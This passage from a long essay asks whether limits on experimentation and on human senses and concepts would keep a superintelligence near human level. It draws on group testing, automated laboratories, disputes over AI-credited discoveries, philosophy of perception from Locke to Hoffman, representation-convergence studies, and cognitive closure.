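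Ten tests in a row take ten weeks, while 999 in a row take about 19 years. The ten tests can also all run in the same week if the tester plans the mixtures in advance. The tester numbers the bottles from 0 to 999 in binary, which takes ten digits. The first mixture contains a drop from every bottle whose first digit is 1, the second from every bottle whose second digit is 1, and so on. Writing 1 for each positive result and 0 for each negative one gives the number of the poisoned bottle. Running tests in parallel saves time even without mixtures, since someone with enough equipment could test every bottle separately in one week, but the mixtures reduce the number of tests from 999 to ten.

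Luuk argues that more informative experiments would reduce the number of tests only by a constant factor. But in the bottle example, the factor grows with the number of bottles, from about 500 ÷ 10 = 50 for 1,000 bottles to about 500,000 ÷ 20 = 25,000 for a million. Luuk is right that more informative experiments would help an oracle little, but only because an oracle already knows which bottle to test.

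It isn't always possible to test many candidates at once. Edison could not have found a good filament material by blending 500 materials into one filament, and a doctor can't give a patient 500 drugs at once. If each test can examine only one candidate and all are equally likely, no order of testing is better than any other. Mixing also fails if it dilutes the poison too much to detect, or if several substances are harmful only together. If each test is wrong 20 per cent of the time, it provides at most 0.278 bits of information, so finding the bottle reliably takes about 36 tests instead of ten.

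Even when candidates must be tested one at a time, good reasoning can show which to try first. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be. Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune the same night, about one degree from the predicted spot. Le Verrier could do this because he had decades of observations of Uranus and an accurate theory of gravity, while biologists who study ageing have nothing comparable.

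### Designs that need less measurement

Bostrom replied to Lee that a smarter designer could find designs that work despite what the designer doesn't know. This suggests another way to need fewer experiments. In the interview for Understanding AI, he compared such designs to Lego bricks, which click into place without anyone measuring them.

For example, suppose an engineer knows only that some quantity lies between 4 and 6, with every value equally likely. A design that works only between 4.9 and 5.1 has a 10 per cent chance of success, so the engineer would have to measure the quantity first. The engineer could skip the measurement by using a design that works anywhere between 3 and 7. Builders do something similar when they make a bridge strong enough to carry several times the expected load. But the tolerant design may be heavier or more expensive, and sometimes it doesn't exist. The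 engineer also has to be right about the range from 4 to 6, which someone must have learned from earlier measurements.

Protein design offers some evidence for Bostrom. Researchers who wanted a new protein to stick to a chosen target often had to make and screen thousands of designs. In 2025 Martin Pacesa and colleagues described BindCraft, a program that uses AlphaFold to design such proteins. Depending on the target, 10 to 100 per cent of the designs they tested worked. Better design therefore greatly reduced the number of experiments, though AlphaFold had learned from structures that laboratories had already measured. A protein that sticks to its target is still far from being a safe drug.

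None of this shows that the nanotechnology Lee and Bostrom discussed would work on the first attempt. Lee doubts that it is physically possible, and expects it to need complex and expensive machinery.

### What automated laboratories have achieved

In a "self-driving" laboratory, a program chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and the program uses the results to choose the next ones. Adedire Adesiji and colleagues reviewed such laboratories in *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (2025) and found that simpler methods of choosing experiments needed a median of six times as many to reach the same goal. The program's advantage tended to grow with the number of variables it could adjust. But the simpler method was often random choice, so the review provides little evidence about how these programs compare with a skilled scientist.

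Nilmani Singh, Huimin Zhao and colleagues (2025) used an automated laboratory in Illinois to improve two enzymes. In four rounds over four weeks, they made and tested fewer than 500 variants of each. One enzyme became about 16 times as active in the reaction they wanted, and the other about 26 times as active at neutral pH. An enzyme of 300 amino acids has about 16 million variants with just two changes, so they tested only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

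Other researchers have made the experiments themselves more productive. Many robotic laboratories mix chemicals, wait for the reaction to finish, measure the product and start again. In 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University let the chemicals flow through the apparatus while changing the mixture continuously, and took a measurement every half second. This produced at least ten times as much data in the same time, although the reactions were no faster. Luuk's model leaves out this kind of improvement.

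In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported on a much larger project. GPT-5 designed experiments to make a protein more cheaply outside living cells, and Ginkgo's robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds. The best mixtures cut the cost by 40 per cent from the previous record. People still handled the reagents and helped to improve the procedure, and the result covers only one protein. Both companies had a commercial interest in the project's success.

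These projects show that automation and better choices can speed up some laboratory work several times over. But their experiments were cheap, gave results within hours or days, and had a clear number to improve. In a trial of a drug against ageing, researchers may wait decades to see who lives longer. The most useful discovery for such a trial would be an early sign, perhaps in the blood, that reliably predicts the result. Researchers would have to follow some people for a long time to confirm that the sign works, but later trials could then be much shorter.

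### Who found the enzyme system?

It is hard to tell how much time an AI has saved when people had already done much of the work. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said that its AI model Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. But a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

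Claude added little if those findings already contained the main result, but its reasoning may have saved the group a lot of time if they were measurements that nobody had yet been able to explain. Researchers could test this by checking whether the same model reaches the same conclusion from the published literature alone, and then again with the group's findings added. They would need a version of the model that had not seen any reports of the discovery.

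A similar dispute followed Google's announcement of its AI "co-scientist" in February 2025. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent about ten years studying how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. The AI took two days to propose the explanation they had reached but not yet published. New Scientist later pointed out that the AI had received a 2023 paper by the team that contained a key part of the answer.

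Comparing ten years with two days is misleading in any case, because the team spent much of its time on experiments. The AI proposed several hypotheses, and the team's experiments showed that the first one was right. If the team had started with that hypothesis, it might have avoided years of work on wrong ideas, but it would still have had to run the experiments that confirmed it.

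## Judging whether human senses fix what can be known

Even a machine that ran its own experiments would start with instruments and words that came from people. The argument from knowledge therefore rests partly on a claim about perception. Some doubters hold that we describe the world as human senses and concepts present it, not as it is in itself, a view that can be called human-centric reality. They infer that a machine taught by us could never get beyond that description. Locke, Kant and the biologist Jakob von Uexküll all wrote about such limits, but they disagreed about what lies beyond our reach.

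### Locke on missing senses

In *Of the Extent of Human Knowledge*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke argued that we get simple ideas, such as yellow, hot or round, from our senses or from noticing what our own minds do. We can combine these ideas freely, but we can't invent new simple ones. Locke thought that creatures elsewhere in the universe might have senses, and therefore simple ideas, that we lack. He compared anyone who denied this because he couldn't imagine such ideas to a blind man who insisted that there was no such thing as colour.

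We also miss things for which we do have the right ideas. Everyone knows what size, shape and motion are, but most bodies are too far away or too small for us to perceive. Locke wrote that if we knew the shapes and motions of the particles in opium and in the human body, we could tell without testing it that opium makes people sleep, just as a watchmaker can tell that a scrap of paper on the balance will stop a watch.

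Locke called this second kind of ignorance "incurable", which was too pessimistic. In 1973 pharmacologists found the brain receptors that opium's main ingredient acts on, and in 2012 structural biologists published the atomic structure of the most important one.

So Locke thought some qualities were entirely beyond us, and others were out of reach only because our senses are weak. Unlike the doubters, he concluded that because human senses are so few and dull, people were probably "one of the lowest of all intellectual beings". He expected higher minds to have more information, because they would perceive more, and to reason better, because they would see at a glance connections that we find slowly or not at all. Locke was thinking of angels and the inhabitants of other planets, and he had no evidence of either. But he was right that weak human senses are no reason to think that nothing could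 know more than we do.

### Kant on appearances

Immanuel Kant went much further in his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He argued that space and time are forms that our minds give to whatever we perceive, and that concepts such as cause and effect also come from us. The usual comparison is with someone who has worn blue spectacles since birth and can safely predict that everything she sees will look blue. Kant thought we can be certain in the same way that every object we experience will be in space and time and will obey causal laws. But he held that this certainty covers only appearances, meaning things as we experience them, and that we can know nothing about what things in themselves are like.

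Scholars still disagree about what this means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Idealism*, probably no other major question about Kant has produced so little consensus. Many of Kant's contemporaries thought that appearances were something like the contents of our minds and that things in themselves were a second set of objects behind them.

Gerold Prauss and Henry Allison read Kant as describing only one set of objects and two ways of thinking about it. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant, Immanuel (1724–1804)*, one concept of an object includes the conditions under which we can perceive it, and the other leaves them out. On this reading, we know nothing about objects under the second concept because it leaves out everything that lets us know them. Rae Langton (1998) reads Kant as saying that we know how things affect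 each other and us, but not what they are like on their own.

On all these readings, Kant denies that we can know anything about things in themselves, but this doesn't reduce what science can know, because science studies appearances, such as a patient's fever, scan and recovery. If the best possible diagnosis from a patient's file is right 80 times in 100, Kant gives no reason to lower that figure or to think that doctors have reached it. He also wrote that we cannot judge whether other thinking beings perceive under the same conditions as we do, so a doubter can't cite him to claim that a machine must share our conditions. Even if it did, it could still know far more about appearances than we do.

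### Uexküll and the tick

Uexküll's best-known example, from a 1934 book with Georg Kriszat, is a tick that waits on a twig for a mammal to pass. The tick has no eyes. It drops when it smells butyric acid, which mammals' skin gives off. If it lands on something warm, it crawls until it finds a hairless patch and bites. Uexküll used the word *umwelt* for the part of the world that an animal can sense and act on. The tick's umwelt contains a smell, some warmth and the feel of hair and skin, but no forest or sky.

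People have an umwelt too, and Uexküll thought that no animal can step out of its own. Yet he and others used experiments to learn things about the tick that the tick itself doesn't know. They worked out which acid makes it drop, and they concluded that it can't taste blood from the fact that it will drink any liquid of the right temperature through a membrane. In Uexküll's view, we can't experience another animal's world as that animal does, but he could still find out what was in it.

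People can discover signals that no human sense picks up. In 1801 the physicist Johann Ritter discovered ultraviolet light by putting paper soaked in silver chloride just past the violet end of a spectrum, where he could see nothing. The paper darkened faster there than in the visible light. Later in the century John Lubbock showed that ants carry their young out of ultraviolet light, so people had discovered part of the ants' umwelt, or perceived world, that was missing from their own.

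### Does evolution hide the world from us?

The modern version of the worry comes from evolutionary theory. In *Interface theory of perception*, Donald Hoffman, Manish Singh and Chetan Prakash argue that natural selection shaped our senses to keep us alive, which is not the same as showing us the truth. Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop. A file's icon may be blue and rectangular, but the file itself is neither. The icon is useful because it hides the circuits and lets you get on with your work. In his view, even space, time and physical objects are icons.

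A worked example shows why useful signals and accurate ones can differ. Suppose a creature needs salt, but too much is as bad as too little. A patch of ground has an amount from 1 to 8, all equally likely, with these payoffs:

| Amount of salt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The creature can tell only two signals apart, and it has to choose between two patches. If it sees "little" for 1 to 4 and "much" for 5 to 8, each signal means an average payoff of 4.5. Its signals never help it choose, so it gets 4.5. Now suppose it sees "good" for 3 to 6 and "bad" for the rest. Good patches are worth 8 on average and bad ones 1. At least one of the two patches is good three times in four, so the creature gets

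0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 1 = 6.25

Both creatures receive one bit of information about each patch, and the one that sees good and bad makes better use of it.

In 2010 Hoffman and two co-workers simulated populations of such creatures, which competed for territories and paid a cost for the information they used. Creatures with crude signals tuned to payoffs often drove out creatures that saw the exact amounts. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020) then turned the idea into a theorem. It compares two strategies:

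- The "truth" strategy works out which state of the world is most likely, given its signal, and acts on the payoff of that state.
- The "fitness-only" strategy picks the option with the highest expected payoff and makes no single estimate of the state of the world.

The fitness-only strategy never does worse on average. If a creature has n possible perceptions, and we pick the odds and the payoffs at random, the chance that this strategy does strictly better is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1). This minimum is 80 per cent for 11 perceptions and 98 per cent for 101.

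The theorem is correct, but its "truth" strategy uses the truth poorly, because it considers only the most likely state and ignores the rest of what the creature knows. Suppose a signal means that a bush has a 40 per cent chance of being bare, a 30 per cent chance of having berries and a 30 per cent chance of having nuts. A bare bush is worth 1, and a bush with berries or nuts is worth 10. Nearby is a root that is certainly worth 5. A creature using the truth strategy treats the bush as bare, the most likely state, and chooses the root. One using the fitness-only strategy does better by choosing the bush, which is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.4 on average. But a creature that took all three probabilities into account, and so used more of the truth, would also choose the bush.

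#### Replies to Hoffman

The philosopher Jonathan Cohen objected that Hoffman's creatures do perceive payoffs accurately. This is clearly right in the salt example, since "good" accurately indicates that the amount is between 3 and 6. Hoffman answered in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019) that he and his colleagues had already replied in print to this and Cohen's other objections, including the charge that they misunderstand what representation is. Hoffman can still say that a creature that knows only "good" doesn't know that amounts exist.

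That answer works less well for a creature with more than one goal. Suppose the creature also collects salt to trade, and the payoff is the amount it collects. For trading, "good" and "bad" are useless because both average 4.5, while using "little" and "much" earns 5.5. A creature that has to do both jobs could use both pairs of signals. The four combinations would correspond to amounts of 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, so the creature would be measuring the amount of salt.

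Two published replies make this point in general. Manolo Martínez (2019) argued that Hoffman's result depends on creatures that respond to a single cue. If usefulness depends on several facts that reach a creature separately, such as where the food is and how hungry it is, the creature does best by first working out those facts. Marlene Berke and colleagues (2022) ran evolutionary simulations in which perception stayed fixed while goals varied, just as a stick looks the same whether you want to burn it or fight with it. As the number of independent goals grew, the fittest perceptual systems became more accurate, until an "interface" differed little from a true picture.

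Angelucci et al. reach a similar result for changing environments in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*. Their model predicts that gathering information with no apparent use raises fitness up to a point, even when the creatures being compared use the same number of bits. These models show that selection for usefulness often produces accuracy, and people have an unusually large number of goals. However, none of the models shows that human perception is accurate about everything.

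Critics also charge that the theory undermines its own evidence. Biologists learned about evolution by looking at fossils, animals and DNA. If those are only icons, why should anyone trust what they suggest about how our senses arose? Hoffman replies that his theorem is mathematics, that it needs only an abstract process of variation and selection, and that it concerns perception, not logic. He can also present the argument as a reductio, which assumes the ordinary story about evolution and shows that it defeats itself. That would be legitimate, but it would show only that one of the assumptions is wrong, and that might be the simple model of perception.

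Even if Hoffman is right, his theory is poor support for the view that people are near the ceiling of intelligence. Practical intelligence is about reaching goals, which is what his payoffs measure. If selection tuned our senses to the payoffs of our distant ancestors, those senses are probably poorly tuned to reading scans or designing alloys. We could expect to do better with signals chosen for those tasks.

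### Instruments

Telescopes, microscopes and silver chloride paper provide such signals. Philosophers of science have long disputed whether scientists *observe* anything with them. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that we should believe a good theory's claims about observable things, but can remain agnostic about the rest. He counted a thing as observable if people could perceive it unaided under the right circumstances. Jupiter's moons qualify, because an astronaut could fly there and look. An electron doesn't, because nobody could see one from any distance, although its track in a cloud chamber is visible.

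Ian Hacking replied with two examples. An electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope both show the same small dense spots in blood platelets. They work on different physical principles, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if both produced the same false image. Biologists also use tiny metal grids with a letter in each square. A manufacturer draws the grid at a normal size, shrinks the drawing until the letters are too small to see, and deposits the metal. The letters reappear under a microscope. It is hard to believe that the manufacturer failed to make the grid and the microscope shows one by chance.

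Van Fraassen answered that scientists select and adjust their instruments until the results agree, so some of the agreement is unsurprising. This is a fair description of how laboratories work, but it doesn't explain the grid very well, because the manufacturer knew beforehand what the letters were.

Paul Churchland objected to van Fraassen's boundary between the observable and the unobservable. We can't see some things because they are too far away, and others because they are too small. Van Fraassen lets us believe in the distant things but not the tiny ones, yet Churchland argued that only an accident of our biology lets us change our position but not our size. He imagined humanoids born with an electron microscope for one eye, who would count viruses among the things they see. Van Fraassen replied that "observable" means observable to *us*. If we accepted the humanoids as members of our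 scientific community, viruses would become observable. Until then, we would treat the humanoids as we treat any other instrument.

This reply concedes that the limits of observation can move when the community of observers changes. More importantly, van Fraassen never denied that instrument readings are useful, and a good theory has to predict them correctly. A doctor who took his advice could remain agnostic about whether viruses exist and still prescribe the same drug based on the test result. If van Fraassen is right, we should believe less about what produces the readings, but diagnoses need not get worse.

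In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), Paul Humphreys described how instruments enlarge what we can know. They can extend an existing sense, as a telescope does, or convert one kind of signal into another, as sonar does when it turns echoes into a picture. They can also detect properties that no human sense can, such as an atom's magnetic behaviour. Humphreys thought that computers similarly extend our ability to calculate, and he concluded that human abilities no longer set the limits of science.

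Someone had to look at Ritter's paper to learn what it had recorded, but machines can now process readings that no person sees. At the Large Hadron Collider, bunches of protons cross about 40 million times a second, and electronics and software decide which thousand or so crossings to keep. No person sees the rest. People wrote the rules for what to keep, so their concepts still affect what the collider can discover. But a machine that learns from raw readings can also find patterns that people have no word for, as the network that identified patients' sex from retinal photographs did.

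### Detecting and experiencing

We may never learn from an instrument reading what it is like to be another kind of animal. In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel used the example of bats, which find their way by listening to the echoes of their own cries. If bats are conscious, there is something it is like to perceive the world that way. You can imagine hanging upside down and having webbed arms, but you would learn only what it would be like for *you* to behave like a bat. Nagel didn't think we could learn what it is like for the bat from more facts about its ears and brain, at least with the concepts we now have.

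People know a great deal about how bats perceive. In 1938 Donald Griffin used a detector that made ultrasound audible and found that seemingly silent bats were calling constantly. He and Robert Galambos then plugged the bats' ears, and the bats started flying into wires. Engineers have since built sonar that outperforms bats at some tasks. We can therefore detect what a bat detects, and explain how the bat does it, without sharing its experience.

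For judging superintelligence, detection is usually what counts. A camera can measure how yellow a newborn's skin is and help to diagnose jaundice, whether or not the camera's software experiences yellow. Some tasks may be harder without the experience, such as judging how much a treatment will hurt. Even there, a machine can learn from what patients report. Nagel's argument concerns one kind of knowledge, and it doesn't show how much performance depends on it. (Whether some truths need concepts that our minds cannot form at all, which philosophers call cognitive closure, is a further question.)

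### Do different senses lead to the same picture?

In 1688 William Molyneux asked Locke whether a man born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would recognise them by sight if he were suddenly able to see. Richard Held and colleagues (2011) tested children in India who had been born blind and gained their sight through surgery. At first the children could not reliably match what they saw to what they had felt, but they soon learned to. People seem to be able to learn about the same shapes through either touch or sight.

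Machine learning researchers have asked a similar question about neural networks, some of which are trained only on images and others only on text. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that as networks improve, they converge on one shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learned from. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of the real world. If the hypothesis is right, the choice of senses matters less than the doubters think, because different kinds of data lead to the same model.

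A network represents each picture or sentence as a long list of numbers. Huh and colleagues don't compare the lists directly, because two networks use their numbers differently. They ask instead which items each network places close together. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture they found the ten others that a vision model placed nearest, and for its caption the ten others that a language model placed nearest. The score is the share of neighbours that match:

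score = number of shared neighbours ÷ 10, averaged over all the pairs

If three of the ten pictures nearest to a heron picture have captions that are among the ten nearest to the heron's caption, that pair scores 0.3. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and random neighbours would score about 0.01.

Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. But the best score was only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this means poor agreement or strong agreement with some noise. More strikingly, networks trained only on text arranged colours in roughly the order people perceive them, and so did a method based on which colours occur together in photographs. Like Locke's blind man, a text model cannot see, but it can learn that orange lies between red and yellow.

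Huh and colleagues also offer a proof that certain networks will converge, but the proof assumes that each kind of data preserves all the information about the world. They admit that real data don't. Touch reveals an object's shape but not its colour, and no photograph can express "I believe in the freedom of speech". They found that longer, more detailed captions improved the agreement, as one would expect if missing information was part of the problem.

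#### The tests of 2025 and 2026

Several results from 2025 looked encouraging. Dominik Schnaus and colleagues matched images to words without giving the program any matching pairs, though only on small sets of simple categories. Other results were less encouraging. For example, Sahar Hadgi and colleagues found that networks trained only on three-dimensional shapes agreed less with text.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, February 2026) showed that some measures of agreement rise just because networks get bigger. Bigger networks produce longer lists of numbers, which resemble each other more by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, measured how high the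 scores still went, and counted only agreement above that level.

When they did this for 204 pairs of models, the correlation between agreement and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure that compares the whole arrangement of items, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree about which things are close to each other, but not about how far apart they are.

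Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that vision and language models agree only roughly even on which items are nearest neighbours. Among 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbours may be the few other vehicles. Among millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the agreement score between vision and language models for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections.

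The score stayed steady when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent of items instead of the nearest ten, so text and images do share broad categories. Longer captions helped only up to about 250 words. In tests of 55 language models, the newest ones also did not continue the earlier upward trend on reasoning benchmarks. The researchers conclude that text and images give rise to overlapping umwelten, a word they take from Uexküll, rather than one shared picture.

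*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) tries to explain why these studies disagree. Shi, Han and colleagues show that the measures differ in how much agreement they require, so the same two models can pass one test and fail another. They also attribute the fall in Koepke and colleagues' scores at least partly to scale, since the ten nearest items out of 15 million are much closer together than the ten nearest out of 1,024. Scale is a good reason to expect some fall, but it doesn't explain why models of the same kind kept agreeing under the same conditions. Much of the difference between text and images is therefore probably real.

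Shi and colleagues also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a trend because of how it handles the best-matching layers. When they fixed the layer in advance, some of the trend survived, so they consider agreement about the whole arrangement an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) had separated the pattern of relations between items from the exact distances. Shi and colleagues report that it found agreement even in the network of links that joins all the items with the least total length. But in the text and image models Shi and colleagues studied, about 88 per cent of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this adds little to the earlier evidence.

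#### Agreement about what?

Two networks could be similar for reasons unrelated to reality. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models, whose parameters are random, were more alike than trained ones. Trained models were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. This suggests that some of the similarity comes from shared design. Shared design is a weaker explanation for similarity between a language model and a vision model, which receive completely different inputs.

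*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models might converge on the structure that generates their data, but objects to inferring a single underlying reality from that convergence. One reason for caution is that people supplied all the data, deciding what to photograph and what to say about it, so two networks might agree because both learned what people find worth noticing. Huh and colleagues raise a related worry that developers may be steering their systems towards human ways of thinking.

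Comparing networks with brains wouldn't remove this doubt. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains share the ideal representation, models should resemble brain activity more as they move towards it. But a model that had only learned a human point of view would also resemble human brains more. A better test would use data that nobody had selected for human interest, such as continuous readings from seismometers and satellites. If separate networks trained on each of these represented storms or earthquakes similarly, human interests would be a much less likely explanation.

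Whether different kinds of data lead to the same picture of the world or to different ones, the result wouldn't support the claim that machines must stay near the human level. If the pictures match, human senses haven't confined us to a view that only humans would form. If they differ, a machine that combines text and images with radar, ultrasound and chemical sensors could make distinctions that a person with five senses would miss.

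## Judging whether some truths, or a superintelligence, are beyond human conception

A radar screen lets people detect planes using radio waves they can't sense, but a dog could watch the same screen for years and never learn that a plane was coming. The dog lacks the necessary concepts, and a better screen wouldn't supply them. Some philosophers think that people are in the dog's position for certain truths. They call this cognitive closure, meaning that a mind's make-up prevents it from forming the concepts that some truth requires.

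If they are right, a doubter might argue that machines taught by people can't form the missing concepts either. The doubter might add that we don't really know what we mean by a mind far above ours, because it would have thoughts we can't conceive of.

### Problems and mysteries

The modern debate takes its terms from the linguist Noam Chomsky. In *Reflections on Language* (1975), he distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve even if nobody has solved them yet, from mysteries, which we will never solve. He later gave the example of a rat in a maze, which can learn simple rules about where to turn but will never learn to turn right at every prime-numbered junction. Since people are animals too, Chomsky thinks it would be strange if nothing were beyond our understanding in the way prime numbers are beyond the rat's.

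He also thinks that limits come with ability. A child can learn a language from a few years of untidy speech because the mind considers only certain kinds of grammar. The same restriction would make a language with a completely different kind of grammar very hard to learn.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor generalized the point in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) and called it epistemic boundedness. If a mind's inborn structure restricts which concepts it can form, there are thoughts it can't think, and Fodor doubted that any plausible theory of the mind could do without such restrictions. Such limits are hard to deny, but we still don't know where they are or whether they exclude anything important. For example, most numbers are too long for a calculator's eight-digit display, but a shopkeeper may never need them.

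In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel imagined people whose minds never develop past the age of nine. They could talk and argue, but they would never understand general relativity or Gödel's incompleteness theorem. A few of them might still suspect that there were truths they would never understand. Nagel suggested that other beings could understand things we can't, just as we understand things these people couldn't.

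He was answering Donald Davidson, who had argued in 1974 that we can't make sense of a set of concepts that can't be translated into our own. The permanent nine-year-olds could use the same argument to show that every truth fits into their language, and they would be wrong. Davidson's argument is stronger against the idea of a mind that shares nothing with ours, since we would have little reason to call its noises a language. But nine-year-olds share a great deal with adults, and neither Good's nor Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a totally alien mind.

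### McGinn's argument about consciousness

The best-known attempt to show that one particular truth is closed to us comes from Colin McGinn (1989), in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, and concerns how brains produce consciousness. The main argument runs like this:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains why we are conscious. Call it P. The alternative would be a miracle, which McGinn rejects.
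2. We can't find P by introspection, which shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain.
3. We can't find P by looking at the brain. Our senses show us things laid out in space, and McGinn thinks that no arrangement of things in space could make it clear why there is any experience.
4. We can't infer P from what we see in the brain. Scientists introduce hidden things to explain what they observe, as when they thought of molecules as tiny versions of visible objects. But everything we observe in a brain has a purely physical explanation, so we never need P to account for it.
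5. We have no other way to reach P, so we will never grasp it.

McGinn also argues that a full theory of how brains produce experience would cover the bat's brain, so anyone who understood it would know what the bat's experience is like. If we can never know that, as Nagel suggested in his essay on bats, we can never have the full theory. The argument works only if understanding a theory of an experience requires knowing the experience from the inside. A colour-blind eye doctor seems to be at least a partial counterexample, since she can explain and diagnose other people's colour vision very well.

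The fourth step depends on what counts as data. McGinn considers only what we can perceive of the brain, but researchers who study consciousness also record what people say they experience. They might flash a faint image, ask whether the person saw it, and compare brain activity when the answer is yes with activity when it is no. They then have to explain the link between the activity and the report, and nobody has shown that explaining it could never require a new concept. McGinn himself supports this objection when he denies that understanding a connection requires a single faculty, such as sight or introspection, that reveals both ends of it.

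McGinn supports the third step by asking us to try to imagine something visible in a brain that would remove the mystery, and he expects us to fail. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, objects that the whole closure thesis is an intuition and not an argument. That seems too harsh, since the other steps have premises that people can dispute, but it fairly describes the third.

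Even if the argument works, it is a problem for anyone who argues that machines will be weak because human senses are weak. McGinn describes a "Humean mind", after the philosopher David Hume, in which every idea is a copy of something the mind has perceived. Such a mind could never think of atoms, because it can't perceive them. People can think of atoms, so McGinn concludes that our minds are not Humean and that limited senses don't by themselves limit our concepts.

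McGinn also distinguishes relative from absolute closure. A problem is relatively closed if only some minds can solve it, as with arithmetic, which people can do and armadillos can't, and absolutely closed if no possible mind could. McGinn expects most closed problems to be only relatively closed, but leaves open whether the problem of consciousness is. In his view, even descendants of ours with much bigger brains and greater general intelligence would fail to solve it, as long as they formed their concepts of the world from perception and introspection. A mind that could think about brains the way we think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection, might find the answer easily.

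A superintelligence might outperform us in nearly every field and still be as puzzled by consciousness as we are. That would be a strange gap in its knowledge, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows for exceptions.

### What we can't imagine and what we can't represent

Daniel Dennett, who spent much of his career arguing that science can explain consciousness, criticized a book by McGinn in a 1991 review. He complained that anyone who wants to mark the limits of human thought should at least look at the concepts that new technology has made available.

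In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue that McGinn conflates two meanings of "understand". In the representational sense, we understand something if we have a true theory of it. In the psychological sense, we understand a theory if it makes intuitive sense to us. A theory can make intuitive sense without being true, as Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy did to its readers.

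People can also have a true theory that makes no intuitive sense. In quantum mechanics a particle can be in a superposition of two places, and hardly anyone claims to be able to picture this. Physicists still use the theory to predict the results of experiments, and hospitals diagnose patients with MRI scanners, which depend on quantum properties of atomic nuclei. If quantum mechanics is roughly true, we can represent that part of the world accurately without finding it intuitive.

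Vlerick and Boudry conclude that McGinn has shown, at most, that the true theory of consciousness would never satisfy our intuitions. They don't claim to prove that the human mind can reach every truth. They also suggest the question itself may be a bad one, like asking how an immortal soul gets into a mortal body.

Their criticism fits McGinn's third step very well, because that step is about what we can imagine. It fits the fourth less well, because there McGinn argues that no process of inference would ever lead us to the concept of P. That claim is about whether we could produce the theory, not how the theory would feel. To answer it, a critic has to show that the inference could work, for example by adding people's reports to the data.

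Practical intelligence generally depends on having a usable representation. An agent that can calculate which treatment will work doesn't have to find the calculation intuitive, although intuition may help it find the next theory.

Dennett later used Chomsky's linguistics to argue against the idea of mysteries. Chomsky holds that people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett asked why we couldn't then understand the series of sentences that best states the solution to the problem of consciousness. One reply is that a nine-year-old may be able to follow the grammar of every sentence in a physics textbook and still not understand the physics. Another is that the solution might not be expressible in sentences.

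### Are mathematics and science themselves narrow?

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), the computer scientist and physicist David Wolpert takes this second possibility seriously. All human mathematics consists of finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet, and physics relies on mathematics. Ordinary language has the same form, and people developed it for purposes such as telling stories about a hunt. Wolpert finds it suspicious that a tool developed for such purposes would be exactly what we need to describe all of reality. An ant that understood the world only through scent trails might be equally impressed by how well they describe it.

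Mathematicians often admire category theory because it reduces many branches of mathematics to the same simple ingredients, objects and arrows between them. Wolpert suggests that this simplicity might reflect the simplicity of our minds rather than of mathematical reality, and that we may have produced only the simple part of mathematics.

Finite strings are less restrictive than they look. The digits of π never end, but a short program can print as many of them as you like. Still, there are vastly more real numbers than programs, so for almost every real number, no program can print its digits. This limit on finite strings applies to digital computers as well as to us. We can describe it, though, whereas Wolpert is worried about concepts that we can't even notice are missing.

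Wolpert compares humans to a paramecium, a single-celled creature that can't answer questions about physics or even conceive of a question. Human minds may lack something just as basic to understanding reality. Nobody could give an example, since anyone who could state the missing concept would have it. This makes the suggestion very hard to test, though it doesn't make it false. Wolpert admits that his own essay is a finite string of symbols, so his argument may be incomplete by its own standard. He replies that mathematicians keep trusting their proofs even though Gödel showed that they can't prove their axioms free of contradiction from those axioms alone.

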